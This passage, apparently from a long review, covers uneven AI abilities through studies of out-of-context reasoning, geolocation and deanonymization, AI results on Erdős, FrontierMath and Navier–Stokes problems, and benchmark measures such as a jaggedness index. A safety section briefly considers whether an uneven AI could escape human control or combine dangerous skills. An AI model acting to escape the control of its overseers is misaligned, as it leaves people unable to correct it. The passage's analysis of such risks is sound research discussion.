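| The answer or task is rare in text | Little help | Little help | Large help |
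| Developers trained on other, checkable tasks | Little help | Little help | Large help if software can check answers |
| Learning transfers poorly to new cases | Little help | Little help | Helps mainly on close copies |
| Random slips over many steps | Large help | Little help | Uncertain |

The probability and verifiability explanations both predict that models will be good at programming, since code is common online and easy to check. They differ on tasks that are rare but checkable, such as decoding a message in which each letter has been shifted 12 places in the alphabet. Karpathy's argument implies that practice with automatic checks should make a model good at this task. McCoy and colleagues would expect the model to still do better on messages that decode into ordinary sentences than on those that decode into unlikely ones.

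Karpathy and Sutskever disagree more about how much training can improve models than about today's models. If verifiable rewards are the main cause of unevenness, it should shrink wherever developers find a way to check answers, but if the main cause is poor generalisation, each repair should leave similar problems unsolved.

Random slips explain very little of GPT-4's failure on the sibling problem, because its results hardly changed between runs with the same numbers.

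## Results beyond what was expected, and how to tell insight from recall, 2024–2026

Models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" could also work out facts that no training document stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced a city's name with a code number, then trained a model further on text that gave only the city's distances from well-known cities. The model could then say that the number stood for Paris and use this to answer other questions, such as which country the city was in.

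Locating the city takes three distances. The first puts it somewhere on a circle, the second narrows that to the two points where two circles cross, and the third shows which point is right. The researchers put no examples in the prompt and allowed no chain of thought, so the model must have combined the distances during training. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data rather than the prompt.

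Other models were trained only on the results of coin flips and could then state whether the coin was biased. Some trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. Training sometimes worked where putting the same examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in small models learning complicated patterns. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related work by Betley and colleagues, whose models could describe a behaviour learned only from examples.

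These results seem to conflict with the two-hop experiments, in which models could not combine two invented facts from separate documents without a chain of thought. The difference may be whether the connection helps the model predict its training text. A model that treats the code number as another name for Paris predicts every distance in the text better, so training strengthens that link. In the two-hop experiments, joining the two facts did not make either document easier to predict.

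### Photographs and prose

In the spring of 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 shared many cases in which it named the place in a holiday photograph. People seldom share the misses, so these cases are weak evidence of how often it succeeded. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on single pictures from across Google Street View's worldwide coverage. Many models had a median error below 300 kilometres, and extra tools cut errors by up to 31%. That is impressive for a picture of an ordinary road, but much less precise than readers would expect from the cases users shared.

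Writing can also reveal where its author lives. Someone who complains online about a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. Staab, Vero and colleagues use this example in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), for which they had GPT-4 guess facts such as location, age and income from Reddit users' comments. Its first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time. People had inferred many of those labels from the same comments, so the figure partly measures agreement with human guesses.

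In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to match anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. When their system was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were right, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while older methods found almost none. It relied mainly on what people had revealed about themselves. Huang, Chen and Shu (*Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, 2024) tested whether models could recognize authors from the writing itself. They gave GPT-4 writing samples from 10 or 20 candidates and found that it could attribute a text to one of them without task-specific training.

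In these tests, a model has to connect a clue to facts it already encodes. Naming a famous columnist from one paragraph is harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on the columnist's other work or on the paragraph itself.

### From the olympiad to FrontierMath

Olympiad organisers keep their problems secret until the contest, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. The 2025 results from Google and OpenAI are therefore good evidence of insight rather than recall. Each system scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached silver-medal level, but people first had to translate the problems into formal code, and some solutions took up to three days.

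The olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers. Neither system was available to the public at the time. MathArena, an ETH Zurich project that tests models on new contests, gave the same problems to publicly available models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

FrontierMath contains harder, unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, is meant to be difficult even for specialists. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

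GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had published the corrected set in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise since 2025. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the best model of 2025 had been wrongly marked down on every flawed problem, its true score would still have been only about 47%.

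OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. A score of 97.6% means Astra missed at most one or two problems, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones too, if the corrected set still contains them. But people had already solved every Tier 4 problem, and a correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound.

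### Ten solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post. TechCrunch covered the episode in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025).

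GPT-5 had only found proofs by earlier mathematicians, but the searches were still useful. An old paper may settle a problem without mentioning Erdős, in terms that a keyword search would miss, and a mathematician who doesn't know about it could spend months proving the result again. Finding such a paper requires recognising that two differently worded statements are equivalent. Checking the paper is much easier than finding it.

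### Sixty-eight open problems

In 2026, AI systems began to solve open Erdős problems. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős problems, had criticised its use as a measure of AI progress because many of the problems were obscure and easy. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, written with Adamczewski, he calls this result and two others a watershed.

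Individual successes do not show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that finding ten results in August would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. That figure leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on problems Astra did not solve.

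To measure a success rate, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt counted only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

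Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but Epoch did not count it because the attempt had cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
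| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. Its failures therefore look mostly systematic, in that it solves some problems every time and most problems never. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

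Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

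Astra's score of 3% may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it, especially if the proof relies on theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's 18-page proof about unit distances, whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release earlier that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the release's 722 manuscripts included Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Epoch's $300 limit did not apply to OpenAI's work, so the 17 solutions cannot be compared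 with Astra's two.

### An enzyme and an unpublished thesis

No software can check a discovery in biology the way Lean checks a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

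Scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

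Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his unpublished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, throughout which he had used Claude, described essentially the same finding. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays the New York Times, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude. He fears that Anthropic used the drafts for training. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

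Both statements could be true. Mestre says his group had already analysed data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself, so Claude and the group could have found the same pattern independently. If his dates are right, Claude was not the first to find the system, but that alone does not show that Claude learned about it from him. Comparing Anthropic's training records with the dates of his uploads would give better evidence, but only Anthropic has those records.

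No journal had reviewed the work when Scripps News reported on it in October. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. The pattern in the database is a reason to run experiments, but it may have no use in gene editing.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The company had tried an unreleased model on all six problems then unsolved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Mathematicians were less surprised that this was the one solved. Martin Hairer told NPR, in *AI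 solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that everyone had agreed it would be next.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity *u* changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + Δu + f.

Here *p* is pressure, Δ*u* is the smoothing effect of viscosity, and *f* is an outside force such as stirring. The fluid's density is constant. The question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in finite time.

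This would be easy if any force were allowed, because anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and rearrange the equation to find the force it needs. But that force will normally become infinite too, so OpenAI's agents had to find a flow for which the equation's other terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting narrower and faster. If λ is the width of its core, the length of the core is roughly λ^(1−δ) and its speed grows like λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

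λ² × λ^(1−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ).

This goes to zero as the core shrinks, so an infinite speed does not require infinite energy.

The vortex alone leaves an imbalance in the equation, and the force needed to offset it would grow without limit. The construction therefore adds rapid ripples to the flow. The vortex amplifies each ripple before viscosity damps it, and on average the ripples carry just enough momentum to cancel the imbalance. This creates smaller errors, which further rounds of ripples and corrections reduce. The force that remains near the singularity fades faster than any power of λ.

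The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one is enough for the prize. OpenAI's result settles the two that allow a force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that when most people refer to the problem, they mean the versions without a force. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### What people have checked

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a separate proof in Lean. By late September, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans."

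Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean code does not follow the paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs five and proves the bound differently. The paper and the code also have different formulas for another estimate.

They show why this matters with a simple example. They gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code was correct even though the argument it was supposed to check was wrong.

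Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. OpenAI has said its models may have produced two different proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, worked through the paper's argument and rewrote it in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026), together more than 280 pages long. They claim no original mathematics, but they simplified some steps and added a new model to explain the inner part of the vortex. Their work is the best evidence so far that the written argument also works, though other specialists still need to check their version.

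Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) built on the result in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, which studies flows with the main features of OpenAI's vortex. According to Lei and Ren's summary, they found that a class of such flows stays smooth if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. OpenAI's singularity therefore seems to depend on a force that is smooth but not analytic.

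On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This was its next major claim, and such a proof is half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists on a committee convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the statement in the Lean code matched the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully.

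On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce a singularity without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that no outsider has yet reported confirming that the statement written in Lean, a proof-checking language, matches the Riemann hypothesis. Both articles say that nobody outside the team has checked the new Navier–Stokes claim, and the team has not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

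### Where an answer came from

Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not the model copied it, so finding out how much of a result came from the model requires other evidence.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved when its training data ended, but it may have memorised the method. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that even a famous problem might need only a small change that everybody had overlooked. The First Proof project gets new problems by asking mathematicians for results they have proved but not published. In its second round, referees graded answers from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one, and passed at least one answer on seven of the ten problems.

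A literature search can find older solutions, like the ten that GPT-5 found, but not an unpublished thesis. Altering a problem helps show whether a model has learned a method or only an answer, as it did with the puzzle about Alice's brother. Researchers also need a record of what people contributed, which usually depends on the authors' own accounts. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

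Astra's solution to Erdős problem 74 does well on most of these tests. The problem concerns networks of points joined by lines, and how many colours the points need so that no line joins two of the same colour. Suppose that any *n* points of a network would need only two colours once a few lines were removed, and that the number of lines that must be removed grows extremely slowly with *n*. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

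Nobody had published a solution by August 2026, and no model Epoch has tested has a stated training cutoff later than June. Astra worked without guidance or internet access, using an offline collection of papers from 2022 and earlier. The software that checked its proof kept its own copy of the conjecture, so Astra could not have made the problem easier by changing the wording. Its answer was the opposite of what Erdős had expected, and its six solutions used three different arguments, which would be odd for a model repeating one memorised proof. Nobody has reported testing Astra on an altered version of the problem, and Bloom has only begun to judge how new the ideas are.

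The origin of the forced Navier–Stokes proof is less clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted a proof that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can develop a singularity under a smooth force. Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions, which contained drafts, and had received no answer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that neither OpenAI's researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products is unlikely to have helped improve the company's models, but that this cannot be ruled out.

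The drafts probably did not contain the finished proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster had reported a result only for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, and had held it back because they had not finished verifying it. OpenAI's agents also proved a different Euler result, in which no force acts on the fluid. That makes simple copying less likely, though methods in the drafts could have helped with both results.

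OpenAI's staff also influenced the search. They started it after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, which gave them reason to think success was possible. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. By this account, people directed the search and the agents did the mathematics, but outsiders would need the training records and the full set of prompts to confirm this.

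## Measuring an uneven set of abilities, 2025–2026

GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931, but nobody can tell how well it will do most other things from one result like that. Developers and testing companies usually compare models by running a set of benchmarks and publishing an average score.

An average score doesn't show which tasks a model fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a contest for strong American maths students. That score doesn't help anyone estimate the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, even if they know the question is very easy or very hard.

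A strength can also offset a weakness when several tests are averaged. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its general index and reported the highest factual accuracy it had measured so far, but the model did worse than other leading models on hallucination. A lawyer who can't check every answer might care more about that weakness than about the ranking.

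### Mitchell's objections to benchmarks

In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell argues that benchmark scores can mislead even about the ability they are supposed to measure. One reason is contamination. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. New or altered questions can expose this, as they did with the problem about Alice's brother.

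Accuracy on fixed questions also doesn't show whether a model would still answer correctly if someone changed them slightly. Mitchell cites the kiwi problem, where an irrelevant clause caused mistakes.

A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018, researchers described a neural network that very accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Psychologists who study babies and animals learn to design control experiments that rule out such shortcuts, but Mitchell says AI researchers have not generally adopted these methods. Li and colleagues' pairs of questions, which differed by about a word, are an exception.

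Finally, she objects to testing models with exams written for people, such as IQ tests and the bar exam, because these were designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do other things a lawyer needs to do, but the same score may not predict this for a model.

Mitchell goes further and says that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world. Her examples show that scores can mislead, but not how often. Finding that out requires using test results to predict performance on new tasks and checking those predictions, which some researchers have begun to do.

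### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a measure of unevenness itself. They compare a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − people's average score) / people's standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average person, which puts it ahead of about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

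Some tasks would give enormous values, or none at all if no human can do them. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, so that anything above C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. In their example C is 3, which roughly one person in a thousand would exceed. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across N tasks:

J = √[ ((z′₁ − m)² + … + (z′_N − m)²) / N ],

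where m is the average of the clipped scores. It is 0 when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C.

They work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests, AIME 2025 and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| | AIME score | z on AIME | Puzzle score | z on puzzles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
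| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each differs from that average by about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores average 1.38, and each differs by 0.91. On these tests, the newer model has a higher average and is less uneven.

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a different pair could give the opposite trend. Morris and colleagues present the example as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research.

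The human groups also differ, since the maths scores are relative to experts and the puzzle scores are relative to people in general. If ordinary adults had taken AIME, most would probably have scored close to zero, and both models might have reached the limit of 3. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A more basic problem is that clipping z-scores at 3 can lower the index even when the gap between abilities grows. Suppose a model has z-scores of 4 and 1, and its successor has 8 and 2. The gap doubles from 3 to 6, but the clipped scores go from 3 and 1 to 3 and 2, so the index falls from 1 to 0.5. If both scores pass 3, the index is 0 and the model counts as perfectly smooth, however far apart its abilities are.

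Tests with a maximum score have a similar effect. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of 2.50, while on the puzzles it gives 1.57. A model that got everything right would have an index of 0.47. The index may therefore fall simply because the tests have become too easy. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile, or using a method based on medians.

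### The floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues want safety assessments to track both a model's peaks and its general floor, the level it reaches across all skills. AI companies' safety frameworks focus on peaks in dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. But planning a biological attack takes reasoning, programming and subject knowledge, so a model strong in only one of these may be unable to do it. Morris and colleagues expect a higher floor to make such combinations possible and new dangerous peaks more likely.

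Tracking only a model's weakest abilities would also be risky. For example, a model might suddenly become very good at finding software flaws before banks and power grid operators had improved their defences.

Unevenness could make a model more or less dangerous. A system with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But a very uneven system may depend on people to do what it can't, which would make it less likely to escape their control. A lower index therefore doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Gemini's index fell because its weaker score rose, and by this argument such a rise can also make a model more capable of acting alone. Morris and colleagues offer no data on how unevenness relates to actual harm, and they call for research on it.

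They also discuss doubts about their proposal. Information about jaggedness might confuse users instead of helping them, and the unevenness of a finished product could matter more than that of the model inside it. Unevenness might also be temporary, if sufficiently advanced AI can learn to fix its own weaknesses. They expect it to last but think monitoring it would be worthwhile either way.

### Ten abilities in one score

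*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points would mean AGI.

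| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it could not keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

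They also describe how one ability can cover for the lack of another. For example, a developer can paste a large program into the prompt instead of teaching the model about it. This uses working memory to make up for missing long-term memory, but they argue that it will not scale to tasks that take weeks. Search tools similarly make up for unreliable recall.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the total because it lets high scores make up for low ones. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages of the scores s₁ to s_n:

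M_p = [ (s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p).

When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, M_p is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati's measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's total from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. His starting total for GPT-5 differs slightly from the published 57%.

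This makes weaknesses much more visible, but the result depends on how the formula handles a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. With the scores in the table, that gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. Using one hundredth instead would give 39%, even though no practical test could distinguish between such small amounts of ability.

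Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, and Fourati points out that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages from such different measures could be similar by coincidence.

The choice of abilities is open to Mitchell's objection about human tests. One speed task, for instance, is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Zhou and colleagues argue that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for comparing AI with a clearly specified group of people, but notes that the definition does not specify whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the profile does not show how newer models would do.

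### Rating the questions first

Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the study of larger and more instructable models, start by rating what each question demands. Eleven of their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

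GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. Five people rated a sample, and the ratings they agreed on had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Some benchmarks measured more than their names suggest. Civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning, for example, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second scale. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this. Comparing abilities with demands on each scale explains the expected failure, while an average cannot.

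Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, and OpenAI's o1 got the most questions right. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while reasoning models gained most in reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds, so that result is uncertain.

To predict individual answers, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the eighteen question ratings and a number for how hard the answer was to guess. They then tested it on new questions. When a model had got one question right and another wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. Its probabilities matched actual success rates to within about one percentage point on average.

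A Llama model trained on the full text of the questions ranked them about as well as the simple program did, but its probabilities were off by about four points. It also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model studied. The simple program needed four seconds, not counting GPT-4o's rating of the questions.

Those unseen questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. Zhou and colleagues, who published the work in *Nature* in April 2026, report that their method's advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to estimate, before a model responds, the risk that its answer will be wrong.

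This is good evidence that at least part of a model's unevenness is predictable. The predictions may be weaker for questions with a hidden requirement. If GPT-4o misses that the car has to be at the car wash, it may rate the question as easy.

### Jumps between similar games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does about equally well on similar tasks. A program generated 50 two-player card games with betting, and 12 models played more than 40,000 matches against one another. Because the games were new, the models were very unlikely to have memorised how to play them.

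The researchers measured five features of each game, including the number of situations a player can face and how far the best move depends on what happens next. They then fitted a smooth function that predicts a model's strength on a game from those features and its results on the other 49. What they call local jaggedness, J, comes from the errors in those predictions:

J² = variance of the errors − variance expected from chance.

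A model whose strength rises steadily as games get more complex can have almost no local jaggedness, although Morris and colleagues' index would count the rise as unevenness. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was by far the most locally jagged, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The leading models in the main tournament, held in April and May 2026, were between 0.08 and 0.12. (The unit is the spread of a game's payoffs when both players move at random.)

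The stronger models were also more predictable, at least in these games. However, the five features explained only about a third of the variation in strength for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, so some apparent jumps may come from unmeasured features.

Their correction for chance made a large difference elsewhere in the study. Some models are strong on one game and weak on another. This variation was 62% as large as the variation in models' average strength before the correction, and 34% as large after it. Morris and colleagues' index has no such correction, so chance could account for part of any value it gives.

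The tournament's ranking of the models also predicted their ranking on ten new card games (a correlation of 0.96) and their combined results on six games of other kinds (0.95), including a market and a negotiation. These correlations are higher than Mitchell's criticism would suggest, though they come from games rather than real work. The ranking also shows only which model is likely to be stronger, not where that model will make a mistake.

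### How one general factor fits with large gaps

Epoch AI has found that one general factor explains much of the variation between models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. A single score per model can therefore be useful. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one such score, which is 126 for GPT-4 (range 121 to 130) and 162 for Claude Fable 5 (range 159 to 166).

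This can be true even if every model is very uneven. Here are some invented scores:

| | Writing | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Newer model | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Newest model | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| People | 80 | 50 | 90 |

Each model scores 20 points higher than the one before on every test, so one number per model explains all the differences between them. Yet every model scores 40 points lower at reading clocks than at writing, and the newest is better than people at two tasks and far worse at the third. Factor analysis doesn't detect a weakness that all the models share, because it is based only on how models differ from one another. Jaggedness includes such weaknesses because it is based on a comparison with people.

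A general factor also looks stronger when the models are very different. Nearly everything improved between GPT-4 and Fable 5, so comparing them makes all abilities seem to rise together. In GENSTRAT, the variation from game to game was about a third as large as the variation in the models' average strength. Excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which was much weaker than the rest, raised that ratio to about two-thirds.

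A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation between games, and the games that scored highest on it were those where strong models outperformed weak ones by the most. Much of the rest was specific to particular models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, did better in games where players held more private information.

A factor that researchers extract from scores depends on which models and tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes Zhou and colleagues' method, presents the alternative of fixing a list of abilities in advance. A model's profile then doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison, but it does depend on whether the researchers chose the right abilities.

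A general score can be quite useful for choosing which model to buy, especially if the candidates' scores are far apart. It is much less useful for deciding which tasks to give the model, because it leaves out the weaknesses that all the candidates share.

### One model with two harnesses

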